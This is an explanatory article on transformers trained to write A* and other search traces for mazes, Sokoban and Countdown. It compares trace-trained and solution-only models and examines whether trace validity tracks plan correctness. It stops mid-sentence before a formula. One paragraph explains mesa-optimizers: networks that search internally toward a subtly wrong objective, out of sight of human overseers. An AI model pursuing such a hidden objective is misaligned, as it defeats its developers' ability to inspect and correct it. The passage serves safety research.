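# Transformers trained on search traces and the search they learn

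## What does it mean to train a transformer on search traces?

A search algorithm solves a problem by trying moves and keeping track of what it has tried until some sequence of moves reaches the goal. Navigation software and chess programs use search algorithms. A transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, reads a sequence of tokens (words, numbers or other symbols from a fixed vocabulary) and predicts the next one. In 2024 two research groups ran search algorithms on large numbers of small puzzles, logged the steps as text, and trained transformers to write the log before giving an answer. The log, including its dead ends, is called a *search trace*, and the answer, such as a path through a maze, is called the *plan*.

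The output of such a model looks like a search. Researchers can check whether the model is in fact searching more easily than they can with other models, because they know which algorithm produced the training data. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues against describing intermediate text as thinking, points out that a program can formally verify a trace in a fixed format, while the free-form reasoning of a general language model can't be checked directly.

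### Search problems and three ways to solve them

A search problem consists of a set of states, a set of actions that lead from one state to another, a starting state and a goal. In a maze, the states are the open cells and the actions are steps up, down, left and right. The actions available at the start lead to new states, which offer further actions, and this branching forms the search tree. A plan is a route through the tree from the start to the goal. The tree usually grows far too quickly to explore in full, so the order of exploration matters a great deal.

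Most of the classic search algorithms keep a *frontier* of states they have found but not yet explored, and a *closed set* of states they have finished with. At each step, the algorithm *expands* one state by moving it from the frontier to the closed set and adding its new neighbours to the frontier. *Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) breaks search into components like these and distinguishes the well-known algorithms by how they choose what to explore next.

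Breadth-first search expands the oldest unexpanded state. It covers everything one move from the start, then everything two moves away, and so on. If all moves have equal length, the first path it finds to the goal is a shortest one. Depth-first search expands the newest unexpanded state instead. It follows a single branch until it reaches the goal or a dead end. At a dead end, it *backtracks*, returning to an earlier state to try another action. It needs little memory but may return a needlessly long path.

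A* (pronounced "A-star") expands the state that looks cheapest overall. For each state $n$ it computes

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where $g(n)$ is the cost of getting from the start to $n$ and $h(n)$ is a *heuristic*, an estimate of the cost still to come. The state with the lowest $f$ goes next. For mazes the usual heuristic is the Manhattan distance, the number of columns plus the number of rows between a cell and the goal:

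$$h(n) = |x_n - x_{goal}| + |y_n - y_{goal}|$$

Manhattan distance ignores walls, so it can be too low but never too high. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) states that the search is guaranteed to find a shortest path if the heuristic is consistent, meaning $h(n) \le c(n,n') + h(n')$ for every neighbour $n'$, where $c(n,n')$ is the cost of the step from $n$ to $n'$. Manhattan distance is consistent because each step costs one and changes the distance by exactly one.

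*Beyond A** (Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the Searchformer model, used two of the three puzzles that recur in this research, mazes and Sokoban. Its mazes are square grids with randomly placed walls. In Sokoban, a worker pushes boxes onto marked docks but cannot pull them, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The Sokoban grids are only seven cells by seven, with two boxes, but each state has to record the positions of the worker and both boxes, so there are many more states than in a maze of the same size.

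Gandhi and colleagues used Countdown, a game in which the player must combine four numbers by arithmetic to hit a target. For example, the player can reach 42 from 3, 4, 5 and 10 by computing 4 × 10 = 40, then 5 − 3 = 2, then 40 + 2 = 42. Gandhi and colleagues count $\binom{N}{2} \times 4$ possible moves when $N$ numbers remain. That gives 24 first moves, then 12, then 4, or 1,152 complete sequences. Starting with five numbers multiplies this total by 40.

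### One trace, line by line

Lehnert and colleagues illustrate their format with a 3×3 maze that starts at cell (0,2) and has its goal at (1,0), with the column given first. The prompt lists the start, the goal and the walls. Each line of the trace is either a `create` line, which records that A* has added a cell to the frontier, or a `close` line, which records that A* has moved a cell to the closed set. Both kinds of line give the cell's two coordinates, then $g$, then $h$. The letter "c" before each of the last two numbers marks it as a cost, not a coordinate.

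| Line | $f$ | Why it comes next |
|---|---|---|
| `create 0 2 c0 c3` | 3 | The search opens with the start cell, zero steps from itself and one column plus two rows from the goal. |
| `close 0 2 c0 c3` | 3 | The frontier holds nothing else. |
| `create 0 1 c1 c2` | 3 | This is the only open neighbour of (0,2), since (1,2) is a wall. |
| `close 0 1 c1 c2` | 3 | Again the frontier holds a single cell. |
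| `create 0 0 c2 c1` | 3 | First new neighbour of (0,1). |
| `create 1 1 c2 c1` | 3 | Second new neighbour. The cell (0,2) is a neighbour too, but A* has closed it, and coming back to it would cost more. |
| `close 0 0 c2 c1` | 3 | Both frontier cells have $f = 3$. A* breaks the tie in favour of (0,0). |
| `create 1 0 c3 c0` | 3 | The goal lies next to (0,0), three steps from the start. |
| `close 1 0 c3 c0` | 3 | Another tie, this time with (1,1). A* takes the goal cell and the search ends. |
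| `plan 0 2`, `plan 0 1`, `plan 0 0`, `plan 1 0` | | A* follows each cell back to the one it came from and prints the path in forward order. |

The cell (1,1) appears in the trace but not in the plan because A* found it but never expanded it. A path through (1,1) would have been just as short, so this maze has two optimal plans, and the tie-breaking rule determines which one A* returns. Lehnert and colleagues produced one dataset with a fixed rule, which a model has to infer from examples, and another in which A* breaks ties at random. Breadth-first search would have expanded (1,1) before the goal, because it expands every cell two steps from the start before any cell three steps away. A* saves one expansion on this small maze and can save hundreds on a large one.

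Lehnert and colleagues designed the trace so that the tokens so far are always enough to predict the next one correctly, but the prediction is not easy. The trace never lists the frontier, so to write a correct `close` line, a model has to work out which cells have a `create` line but no `close` line yet, add the two costs for each, and pick the smallest sum. The trace also doesn't name the cell that each new cell came from, so the model has to get that from the most recent `close` line. This bookkeeping continues throughout the trace, and *Dualformer* (Su, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) reports that Searchformer's traces for 30×30 mazes average more than 1,500 tokens.

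The strict format also makes mistakes easy to define. For example, writing `create 2 1` directly after closing (0,1) would be illegal because the two cells do not touch. Closing (1,0) before creating it would also be illegal. A trace is *valid* if every line is a legal step on the given maze and the steps yield the plan that the model then writes. A model can write a valid trace without a correct plan, and vice versa.

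### How a model learns to write it

The training method is next-token prediction, the same as for ordinary language models. Write $s$ for the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens that should follow it. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts its weights to reduce

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid s, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

so that the tokens in the data become more probable. During training the model always sees the correct earlier tokens. At test time it gets only the prompt, writes one token, reads that token back as input, and continues. An early error therefore stays in view for everything that follows. The formula also treats all tokens alike. A wrong coordinate in the plan costs no more than a wrong coordinate in some abandoned corner of the maze.

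Nearly all the models discussed here learn *from scratch*. Their weights start out random, and they train only on puzzles in one artificial notation. Valmeekam and colleagues, for example, took the design of a small commercial language model, discarded its trained weights, and cut its vocabulary to 944 tokens. Lehnert and colleagues' smallest model has 15 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Any search ability these models show must therefore come from the traces and plans in the training set.

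To measure what the trace contributes, researchers train two models on the same problems: a *trace-trained* model, which learns to write the trace and then the plan, and a *solution-only* model, which learns to write only the plan. Lehnert and colleagues found that trace-trained models using a tenth of the training examples beat larger solution-only models. Gandhi and colleagues also report a large advantage from training on traces.

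This comparison doesn't show why the trace-trained model does better. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it does a limited amount of computation for each token. The solution-only model has to output the first steps of its path almost immediately, while the trace-trained model passes through its layers a thousand times or more before it starts its path. The trace might help because it contains the right intermediate results, or only because it gives the model more computation, regardless of what the tokens mean.

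### From scratchpads to search traces

The idea of having a transformer write out its working goes back at least to Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) in *Show Your Work*, who called the working a *scratchpad*. To teach a model to add 29 and 57, they put the steps of school addition into the training text: 9 plus 7 gives 6, carry 1; then 2 plus 5 plus the carried 1 gives 8. They trained models on sums of up to eight digits and tested them on sums of nine and ten digits. Models without a scratchpad failed completely on these longer sums, while larger models did steadily better when they used one.

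Nye and colleagues also had models predict the result of running a Python program by writing each line as it executed, along with the current value of every variable, in a scratchpad. On simple synthetic programs, trained models reached 41.5% accuracy with the scratchpad and 20% without it. But when the models had only 374 real programming problems to learn from, accuracy was 5% with the scratchpad and 10% without it.

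Their explanation of why scratchpads help also applies to search traces. The model can use more computation on harder problems, and it can keep intermediate results in the text instead of entirely in its *activations*, the numbers that pass between its layers. Writing a result down as a definite symbol may also stop small numerical errors from building up. People could also read the scratchpad to see where the model went wrong.

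In school addition, however, each step determines the next, so there are no alternatives to try or abandon. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, identifies this as the gap that scratchpads left, describing them as a store for intermediate results that does not maintain alternative candidate states. That is fair for addition, but the limit comes from what people wrote on the scratchpad. A scratchpad can also hold alternatives, and the `create` lines of an A* trace are a running list of them.

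*Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning* (Yang, Abbeel and colleagues, 2022) moved from arithmetic to search. In imitation learning, a system learns to act from recordings of an expert. The standard approach, behavioural cloning, maps each situation directly to the expert's action. Yang and colleagues pointed out that the "expert" is often a search algorithm whose intermediate steps are already available. Their method, procedure cloning, trains the system to predict those steps before the action. In their maze experiment, they used breadth-first search as the expert. They stored each stage as a grid that marked the cells the search had reached, and then the cells on the path back from the goal to the start. On mazes with new layouts, procedure cloning chose correctly 100% of the time and behavioural cloning 0%.

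Lehnert and colleagues distinguish Searchformer from procedure cloning by stressing that their model learns the failed paths as well as the successful one. This contrast seems overstated, since the grids of Yang and colleagues also contain cells that the search visited but did not use. The clearer differences are that Searchformer writes its search as a string of tokens, and that it outputs a whole plan, while procedure cloning outputs a single action.

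Gandhi and colleagues published their paper at about the same time and made nearly the opposite choices. They used twelve imperfect strategies built on breadth-first and depth-first search, rather than one algorithm that always finds the best answer, and only about 57% of their 500,000 traces reach the target number. They also left the heuristic out of the text because they expected a model to form its own, improvable version of anything left implicit. A Countdown trace therefore shows which states the search visited but not the scores that guided it, whereas an A* trace includes $h$ on every line.

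### Three accounts of what the model has learned

A model that writes a plausible trace and then a correct plan may have learned **the search procedure itself**, which is the most straightforward of several possibilities. The model would then compute each line from the earlier lines by the algorithm's own rule, and the plan from the finished trace. Lehnert and colleagues describe their trace-trained models this way. If they are right, traces should almost always be valid when plans are correct. They should also stay valid on unfamiliar mazes, because the rule for choosing a cell does not depend on how the maze was generated. Harder problems should produce longer traces, as they do for the algorithm, and training on traces that belong to other problems should ruin the model's performance.

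A model might instead have compressed the procedure into **a better heuristic**. Manhattan distance is a crude estimate, and a network that has seen a hundred thousand solved puzzles could learn to judge more accurately which states lead to the goal, and so skip many of the expansions that A* would make. Lehnert and colleagues make a similar claim for Searchformer proper, the version they obtained by further training on the model's own shortest successful traces. They write that it no longer imitates A* and has found a way to solve the puzzles in fewer steps. If so, its traces should be short and its plans correct. In traces that still print costs, the model should sometimes close a cell that does not have the lowest printed $f$, and that choice should turn out to be right. The model should also have trouble when the type of puzzle changes, since a heuristic learned on one kind of maze may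 mislead on another.

Valmeekam and colleagues argue that the model has learned only **the look of the log**, and that it "internalizes the style of the algorithm without acquiring its underlying mechanisms." Such a model would produce well-formed lines with plausible coordinates, but it would sometimes walk into walls or close cells it had never created, more often on unfamiliar problems. Its correct plans would have to come from some computation that the trace does not record. Pairing the training problems with the wrong traces should then make little difference.

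These accounts can be true of the same model on different inputs. A network could apply the A* rule faithfully on mazes like those it trained on and only imitate the format of a trace on others. A valid trace alone does not show which account is true, because the network could in principle solve the maze in its activations and then write a valid trace that fits the solution.

### Search in the text and search in the network

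A transformer can search in the text it writes or in its activations. When it searches in the text, the trace is its memory. The network only has to carry out one small step at a time, because the trace contains everything it needs for the next one. *Internal search* takes place in the activations, between reading the input and producing an output, and leaves no written record. If a model trained only on solutions searches at all, it must do so internally, within its few layers. A model trained on traces could search either way, or combine the two.

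A network can solve mazes by a recognisable method without writing out any steps. *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a network that applies the same layers repeatedly to an image of the maze, blocking off dead ends until the path remains. It was trained on 9×9 mazes and then run on a 33×33 one. The algorithm carries over to the larger maze, but it does not explore a tree of options from the start. Whether it counts as search depends on how broadly the term is defined.

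That experiment was meant to produce small examples of *mesa-optimizers*, which are the main reason safety researchers care whether a system searches at run time. A mesa-optimizer is a trained network that runs its own optimisation, possibly for a different objective from the one its developers trained it on. In situations its training did not cover, a system that runs on learned habits will tend to fail clumsily, while one that searches can find new and effective courses of action. If the searching system's objective is slightly wrong, it will pursue the wrong thing competently. But if the search is a distinct part of the network with an identifiable goal, developers might be able to find that goal and change it. Where the search happens also matters for oversight. People can read a search in the text, as long as the model does the work there, but they would need tools for interpreting activations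 to follow an internal search.

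## Can a transformer learn to reproduce A* step by step?

Lehnert and colleagues built Searchformer in two stages. They first trained transformers to copy A* as exactly as possible, then fine-tuned one of them on its own shortest successful traces, which they call search dynamics bootstrapping. The first stage more directly tests whether a network can run the algorithm, because A* provides the right answer for every token.

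### The models and the two datasets

The models each have an encoder and a decoder, adapted from Google's T5 language model. The encoder reads the prompt and turns each token into a list of numbers. The decoder writes the response one token at a time. It can use the encoder's output and everything it has written so far, so it can look up a wall or an earlier `create` line when the next step depends on one.

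For mazes, Lehnert and colleagues trained models with 15, 46 and 175 million parameters, with six, eight and nine layers respectively in both the encoder and the decoder. They departed slightly from the plain next-token objective by averaging the error within each response before averaging across responses, so a token in a short trace counts for more than one in a long trace.

Each maze has walls in 30% to 50% of its cells, placed at random, and a random start and goal. Mazes whose shortest path was shorter than one side of the maze were discarded. The mazes measure 10×10, 20×20 or 30×30, and the training sets range from 50,000 to a million examples. No test maze appears in training.

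The traces came from two versions of A*. The deterministic version takes neighbouring cells in the same order and breaks ties by a fixed rule, so each maze has exactly one right trace and one right plan, which makes a model easy to grade. The non-deterministic version shuffles the neighbours and breaks ties at random. It follows the costs just as strictly and is no less efficient, but two runs on one maze can produce different traces and different optimal plans. Lehnert and colleagues wanted this variety partly because real problems often have several best solutions. They also needed traces of varying length for the second stage, which picks out the short ones.

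### Grading the trace or grading the plan

For models trained on deterministic traces, a response passes only if every token matches the output of A*, so a single wrong cost value makes it fail.

Exact match makes no sense when many traces are right. For the non-deterministic data, Lehnert and colleagues drew 64 responses to each problem and counted the problem as solved if at least one of them ended in an optimal plan. They call this criterion *any-optimal-64*. It is much more lenient, first because it ignores the trace completely, and second because 64 attempts are a lot. If a model finds an optimal plan with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, its chance of passing is

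$$1 - (1 - p)^{64}$$

which is already 96% when $p$ is only 5%. A high score on this test shows that a model can find a shortest path if someone else picks out the good answer. It says little about how reliably the model runs A*.

### Results on mazes

On more than 90% of the unseen mazes, the trace-trained models wrote responses thousands of tokens long without a single wrong token. Solution-only models had to write only a few hundred tokens, but they did much worse when trained on 100,000 examples or fewer.

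Exact match puts the solution-only models at a slight disadvantage. When a maze has several shortest paths, they must predict which one the tie-breaking rule would select, but their training data leaves out the search in which the ties came up. Any-optimal-64 removes this disadvantage, and the gap remains. Su and colleagues, a largely overlapping team at Meta, published detailed figures for 15-million-parameter models trained on 100,000 non-deterministic examples. They tested the models on 1,000 mazes of each size and also counted how often at least three of the 64 plans were optimal.

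| Maze size | Solution-only: 1 of 64 optimal | Trace-trained: 1 of 64 optimal | Solution-only: 3 of 64 optimal | Trace-trained: 3 of 64 optimal | Average trace length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15×15 | 72.0% | 94.6% | 68.9% | 90.1% | 495 |
| 20×20 | 56.3% | 98.3% | 52.0% | 95.5% | 851 |
| 25×25 | 39.7% | 95.2% | 34.7% | 85.7% | 1,208 |
| 30×30 | 30.0% | 93.3% | 26.0% | 82.4% | 1,538 |

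The solution-only model's score falls by more than half from the smallest mazes to the largest, while the trace-trained model's barely declines. However, the stricter count shows that some of the trace-trained model's success was luck. On about 11% of the 30×30 mazes, it found an optimal plan only once or twice in 64 attempts. Its attempts also varied more, producing an average of 7.6 different correct plans per 30×30 maze, against 1.9 for the solution-only model, so it had more to gain from 64 attempts.

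When data was scarce, making the solution-only models bigger did not help much, but giving them more data did. With a large and diverse enough training set, they also learned to predict optimal plans. For the trace-trained models, size mattered only with the smallest training set, 50,000 examples. So on these mazes, training on traces mainly reduced the amount of data the models needed.

### Why mistakes did not pile up

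The perfect traces are surprisingly long, given that the model can make a mistake at any token and an early mistake stays in its context while it generates the rest. If the chance of a mistake is the same at every token, the model can make only about one mistake in 14,000 tokens to get a 1,500-token trace perfect 90% of the time.

Lehnert and colleagues attribute the advantage of the trace to what they call "on-demand computation". A solution-only model can do little computation before its first move, so it may learn correlations between mazes and paths that don't hold on new mazes. A trace-trained model can work in small steps. To write the `create` lines after closing a cell, it checks up to four neighbours against the walls and the earlier lines, adds one to the cost so far, and calculates a distance from two pairs of coordinates. Choosing which cell to close next is harder, but the costs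 it needs are already in the text. A long trace is therefore a series of fairly easy predictions, and the error rate on each can be low enough for the whole trace to be correct. Harder problems also get more computation because their traces are longer, as with a scratchpad.

Theory supports half of this account. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, consider the problem of deciding whether one point in a network of one-way connections can be reached from another. They show that a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot solve this problem for every network if the number of steps it writes grows only with the logarithm of the network's size. The proof assumes a conjecture that most complexity theorists believe. The result suggests why skipping the search hurts performance, but it concerns networks of unlimited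 size, and a 30×30 maze is small. It also does not show that a model given room for a full trace will learn to use it. Lehnert and colleagues did not test that directly, because they did not train a comparison model on equally long traces with the wrong content.

Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026), in *Planning with Transformers*, are more pessimistic about long traces. They put Searchformer's decline on larger mazes down to the growing text that the model has to read at every step. Let $\epsilon$ be the chance of an error in one step when the model sees only what it needs, and let $c$ be the highest chance of recovering from an error. They prove that over a very long run the probability of failure is at least

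$$1 - \frac{c}{c + \epsilon}$$

If irrelevant text accumulates, the error rate in their model of the process climbs towards $1 - 1/V$, the rate for guessing blindly among $V$ possible tokens, and this value replaces $\epsilon$ in the bound. With $V = 1{,}000$, $c = 0.001$ and $\epsilon = 0.0001$, this raises the bound from 9% to 99.9%.

These limits apply to endless runs, though, and the decline they are supposed to explain is small. In the figures from Su and colleagues, the trace-trained model does better on 20×20 mazes than on 15×15 ones, although the traces are 70% longer. It is also unclear how much of an A* trace is irrelevant. A cell that the algorithm created a thousand tokens ago may still be on the frontier, in which case the model has to take its cost into account. Length alone would cause some decline, since even at a constant error rate, a longer trace is more likely to contain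 an error.

Futuhi and Sturtevant also built an alternative in which an ordinary program stores the pending states and gives the network only the current one. Their network carried out 450 depth-first searches in mazes of up to 31×31 cells and failed once. This is impressive for the combined system, but it doesn't isolate the effect of growing text, because the program also chooses what to explore next, which is the hardest part of writing an A* trace.

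### Sokoban

Lehnert and colleagues repeated the comparison on Sokoban, using only non-deterministic traces. Here the heuristic pairs each box with its closest dock and adds up the Manhattan distances. Some traces had almost 100,000 tokens, too many to fit in their processors' memory, so the researchers dropped every puzzle whose trace exceeded 10,000. They tested on 200 puzzles with traces of similar length to those in training, so the results exclude the puzzles that are hardest for A*.

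| Model | Optimal plan in 64 attempts | Any correct plan in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 45M solution-only | 86.8% | 90.3% |
| 45M trace-trained | 90.8% | 92.5% |
| 175M solution-only | 90.0% | 95.7% |
| 175M trace-trained | 93.2% | 95.2% |
| 757M solution-only | 92.2% | 96.5% |

(The paper gives the size of the largest model as 757 million parameters in its results table and 747 million in its text.)

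Among models of equal size, training on traces raises the share of puzzles solved with an optimal plan by three or four percentage points. Lehnert and colleagues stress that the 175-million-parameter trace-trained model also beats a solution-only model four times as large, but the lead is one percentage point, or two puzzles out of 200, which is within the reported standard errors. When any correct plan counts, traces make no clear difference at 175 million parameters, and the largest solution-only model scores highest. The solution-only models were already good at these puzzles, so traces had much less room to improve results than on large mazes.

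The 45-million-parameter trace-trained model copies A* less reliably than the 90.8% in the table suggests, because that figure requires only one good response in 64. Only 56.3% of the model's individual responses ended in an optimal plan, and another 2.2% ended in a correct plan that was longer than necessary. A* itself would have found an optimal plan every time, because its heuristic never overestimates the remaining cost, so almost 44% of the responses must have departed from the algorithm somewhere or stopped before finishing.

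The model's traces were on average about as long as those of A* when it found an optimal plan, and much longer when its plan was correct but longer than necessary. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A* Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar result for language models fine-tuned on A* searches for logical proofs. The models searched about as efficiently as A* on the problems they solved, and their limitation was accuracy. Both findings are subject to a selection effect, because searches that go badly wrong seldom reach a solution and so are left out of the comparison.

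A network can also be too small to benefit from traces. Gai and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with 0.68 million parameters on 5×5 Sokoban puzzles with a single box, using traces in a notation close to Searchformer's. The traces came from a modified A* that, at each expansion, considered only the two moves that another small network rated most probable. Models trained from scratch on these traces solved fewer puzzles than a model of the same size trained on plain solutions, the reverse of what Lehnert and colleagues found. More data, longer training and different trace formats did not make the small models match the search that produced the traces. Larger models came closer, though the largest had 11.5 million parameters, still fewer than the smallest Searchformer model. The likely explanation is that writing a trace is harder to learn than writing a plan, and helps only once a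 network can reliably keep track of the search.

### What a perfect copy is evidence of

The strongest evidence that a transformer can reproduce A* is the exact-match result on deterministic mazes, the only one of these results for which anyone graded the trace. Memorisation can't explain it, because the test mazes were new. Loose imitation of the format can't explain it either, because the trace contains too many choices. A 1,500-token trace has about 300 lines, and up to half of them record a choice of which cell to close. To get all of those choices right 90% of the time, a model can make only about one wrong choice in a thousand. On these mazes, the network almost always makes the same choices as A*, including the arbitrary tie-breaks.

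The network may still not have learned the rule "close the cell with the lowest $f$". A step towards the goal leaves $f$ unchanged, since the cost so far rises by one and the heuristic falls by one, while a step away raises $f$ by two. A network could therefore get many lines right by continuing from a recent cell whenever that cell is closer to the goal. It would need to compare cells across the frontier only when the search hits an obstacle and has to jump back. It might have learned to handle those jumps only for frontiers of the size and shape that 30% to 50% random walls produce.

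The tests could not expose such a shortcut because the test mazes came from the same generator as the training mazes and had the same sizes. On those mazes, the full procedure and a set of heuristics that work on familiar cases would produce the same tokens. Exact match also doesn't measure what happens after a mistake, because the first wrong token counts as failure. Good any-optimal-64 scores don't establish that the search was valid either, since Valmeekam and colleagues later checked the original Searchformer's traces and found that valid traces and correct plans do not always occur together.

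Only problems outside the training range can distinguish between the two possibilities, and the models may do worse on them. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* reports that teaching a transformer the steps of depth-first search made the task easier to learn, but the model "still struggles on larger input graphs".

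## Do the models follow the algorithm on new and harder problems?

Valmeekam and colleagues tested whether trace-trained models run A* or rely on shortcuts that suit familiar mazes by grading the trace separately from the plan. They wrote a program that checks an A* trace line by line and ran it on the models' output for five kinds of maze. Each model had seen only one of the five kinds in training.

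### Replaying a trace

The program, which they call a validator, keeps a real frontier and a real closed set and carries out every line of the model's trace on them. The 2026 revision of the paper sorts what can go wrong into seven kinds of error:

- a line does not parse as a complete `create` or `close` step
- the model creates a cell that is a wall
- the model creates a cell that does not touch the one it last closed
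- the model returns to a cell it has already closed
- the model closes a cell that is not in the frontier
- the trace ends without closing the goal
- the plan differs from the path that the trace yields

A single error makes the whole trace invalid. A separate, simpler check applies to the plan, which must lead from the start to the goal by legal moves but need not be the shortest route.

This list omits the rule that defines A*, which is to always close the frontier cell with the lowest $f$. The 2025 version of the paper included an error category for breaking this rule. The revised error table has no such category, yet its categories add up to 100%. Either none of the thousands of traces first went wrong in this way, or the revised validator no longer checks for it, which seems more likely. No category covers wrong cost values either. A trace that passes may therefore be a legal search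 that explores the maze in a different order from A*. The better-heuristic account predicts such departures, and the validator might not detect them.

### Five kinds of maze

The models have 380 million parameters, about twice as many as the largest Searchformer maze model, and can handle up to 32,000 tokens. For the main experiments, Valmeekam and colleagues trained each model on 500,000 mazes of 30×30 cells, all from one generator, and tested it on 1,000 new mazes from each of five generators.

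Three of the generators (Wilson's algorithm, Kruskal's algorithm and randomised depth-first search) make mazes without loops, so there is exactly one route between any two open cells. Wilson's algorithm is equally likely to produce any such maze, Kruskal's tends to produce short dead ends, and depth-first search tends to produce long corridors. The other two generators allow loops. Drunkard's Walk digs cells out of solid wall along a random walk, which leaves cave-like chambers. The Searchformer-style generator places walls at random, as Lehnert and colleagues did.

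The Wilson-trained model solved 79.9% of new Wilson mazes, and 97.7% of its correct plans followed a valid trace. It solved none of the Drunkard's Walk mazes. The model trained on Searchformer-style mazes solved a smaller share of its own kind but still solved mazes of every other kind. The table compares the Searchformer-style model with two models from the 2025 version of the paper, which trained on a tenth of the data. Each cell gives plan accuracy, then the share of correct plans that had a valid trace.

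| Test mazes | Loops | 50,000 Wilson mazes | 50,000 Searchformer-style mazes | 500,000 Searchformer-style mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | no | 50.1% / 95.2% | 28.5% / 81.8% | 40.8% / 89.0% |
| Kruskal | no | 49.7% / 96.2% | 31.7% / 77.9% | 44.6% / 93.0% |
| Depth-first search | no | 30.8% / 82.1% | 12.0% / 66.7% | 19.9% / 85.4% |
| Drunkard's Walk | yes | 2.5% / 4.0% | 44.3% / 87.6% | 62.1% / 85.2% |
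| Searchformer-style | yes | 0% / – | 47.0% / 63.4% | 56.2% / 81.1% |

More training data helped only one of the two kinds of model to generalise. Training on ten times as many Wilson mazes raised accuracy on Wilson mazes by 30 percentage points, but accuracy on Drunkard's Walk mazes fell from 2.5% to zero. Training on ten times as many Searchformer-style mazes raised accuracy on every type of maze.

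The validity figures can overstate how well a model follows the algorithm on kinds of maze it rarely solves. The few it solves are probably those with short traces, which are the easiest to get entirely right. Multiplying the share of mazes solved by the share of those with valid traces gives the share of all mazes on which the model wrote both a valid trace and a correct plan. For the model trained on 500,000 Searchformer-style mazes, that share is 46% on Searchformer-style mazes, 53% on Drunkard's Walk, 36% on Wilson and 17% on depth-first mazes.

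These figures also vary by chance between training runs. A second run from different random starting weights reached 64.9% accuracy on Searchformer-style mazes. Its reported validity is just below its accuracy on every type of maze, so its validity figures are probably shares of all responses, unlike the others. If so, 91% of its correct plans on the kind of maze it was trained on had valid traces, compared with 81% in the first run.

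All these scores are low compared with those of Lehnert and colleagues, whose smaller models wrote perfect deterministic traces for more than 90% of new mazes. The two groups used different network designs, training settings and versions of A*, and it is unclear which difference matters most. But the 56% accuracy evidently comes from one network trained in one way, so it doesn't establish a limit on transformers.

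### Corridors and loops

The Wilson-trained models do as well on Kruskal mazes as on Wilson mazes, but their performance drops sharply on mazes with loops. A* handles mazes with and without loops in the same way. The drop is probably because part of the algorithm is never used in mazes without loops.

A Wilson maze has no loops, so when A* closes a cell, the only neighbour it has already reached is the one it came from. A model can get every `create` line right with the rule "create each open neighbour except the previous cell". In a maze with loops, two branches of the search can reach the same cell, and A* then has to check whether the cell already has a line and whether the new route is shorter. Half a million Wilson mazes contain no example of this. A model that used the simpler rule in an open cave would keep creating the same cells by different routes, and its trace could go on almost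 indefinitely.

The layout of the mazes may also contribute to the errors. Maze generators usually put rooms on alternate cells and then open some of the walls between them. On a 30×30 grid, this gives 225 rooms and 224 openings, and the same quarter of the cells are walls in every maze. If the mazes of Valmeekam and colleagues follow this pattern, their Wilson-trained model never had to create those cells during training, but has to in caves. Solution-only models trained on Wilson mazes also scored 0% on both types with loops, so the failure is not limited to models that write traces.

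Training on mazes with loops carries over to mazes without them. The Searchformer-style models had to learn the full check for repeated cells, and they need it less often when there are no loops. Their results are weakest on depth-first mazes, where long corridors lead to long paths.

The Wilson-trained model seems to have learned as much of A*'s mechanism as its training mazes required, which is enough for any maze made of corridors but does not work in caves. This explanation fits these results better than that of Valmeekam and colleagues, who read the collapse as a sign that the model has picked up the style of A* without its mechanism.

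### Where the traces go wrong

A model that had learned only what the log looks like should write lines that are well formed but illegal. Valmeekam and colleagues published a breakdown of the first error in each response, pooled over all five maze types, for the two models trained on 500,000 examples.

| First error | Wilson-trained | Searchformer-style-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Line does not parse | 35.8% | 31.1% |
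| Closes a cell not in the frontier | 10.2% | 18.0% |
| Plan differs from the trace | 8.2% | 6.7% |
| Creates a wall cell | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Never closes the goal | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Returns to a closed cell | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Creates a cell that is not a neighbour | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| No error | 42.6% | 39.7% |

Malformed lines are the most common failure, while walls and impossible jumps are rare. Mere imitation of style would produce nearly the opposite pattern. A model trained on swapped traces, which writes a log unrelated to its maze, created a wall cell as its first error in 30.5% of responses.

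The parsing category probably includes responses with other errors, however. The validator checks for syntax errors first, so a malformed line anywhere puts the whole response in this category, whatever went wrong earlier. A trace that reaches the 32,000-token limit would usually stop mid-line and be counted here too. The counts therefore can't show whether the Wilson-trained model goes round in circles on mazes with loops.

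The third row is more of a problem for the view that these models compute the plan from the trace. In those responses, the search is legal and reaches the goal, but the model then writes a different path from the one it found. The Wilson-trained model does this after about one in six of its otherwise error-free traces. Reading off the path is harder than it looks, because the model has to work out from the order of the lines which cell each one came from.

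Some correct plans also follow invalid traces. Confusion matrices in the paper's appendix count how often valid and invalid traces occur with correct and incorrect plans, and all four combinations occur. *Position*, from the same group, concludes that validity and correctness are only loosely correlated. For the Searchformer-style model, however, a rough calculation from the published figures shows a strong association. Averaged over the five test sets, 44.7% of its plans were correct and 39.7% of its responses contained no error, so correct plans with flawed traces make up only 5% or 6% of all responses. When a response contained an error, the model still reached the goal about one time in ten. The association is partly a matter of definition, since a plan that departs from its trace counts as an error.

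A correct plan after an invalid trace also doesn't prove that the model found the plan by some other means. If the model creates one wall cell in a corner that it then abandons, the trace is invalid but still contains everything needed for the right path. The best evidence that a model can find plans by other means comes from the smaller Wilson-trained model on Drunkard's Walk mazes. It produced 25 correct plans in 1,000 attempts, but only one had a valid trace, so whatever computation produced the other 24 rarely succeeds.

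Valmeekam and colleagues also ran their validator on Lehnert and colleagues' original models, which had 15 to 175 million parameters. They checked 6,400 responses in each of five runs, all on 30×30 mazes. At every model size, a significant number of correct plans followed invalid traces. Errors in the training data can't explain this, because fewer than 1% of the training traces contained any. The result can be reconciled with the perfect copies that Lehnert and colleagues reported. Those came from models trained on deterministic traces, and Valmeekam and colleagues may have checked the models trained with random tie-breaking. If the responses were sampled randomly, occasional unlikely tokens would also have made some otherwise valid traces invalid.

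### One bad line in 850

Because one error invalidates a trace, validity says little about how often a model makes mistakes. Suppose a model gets each line right with probability $q$, independently of the others. The chance that a trace of $L$ lines is valid is then

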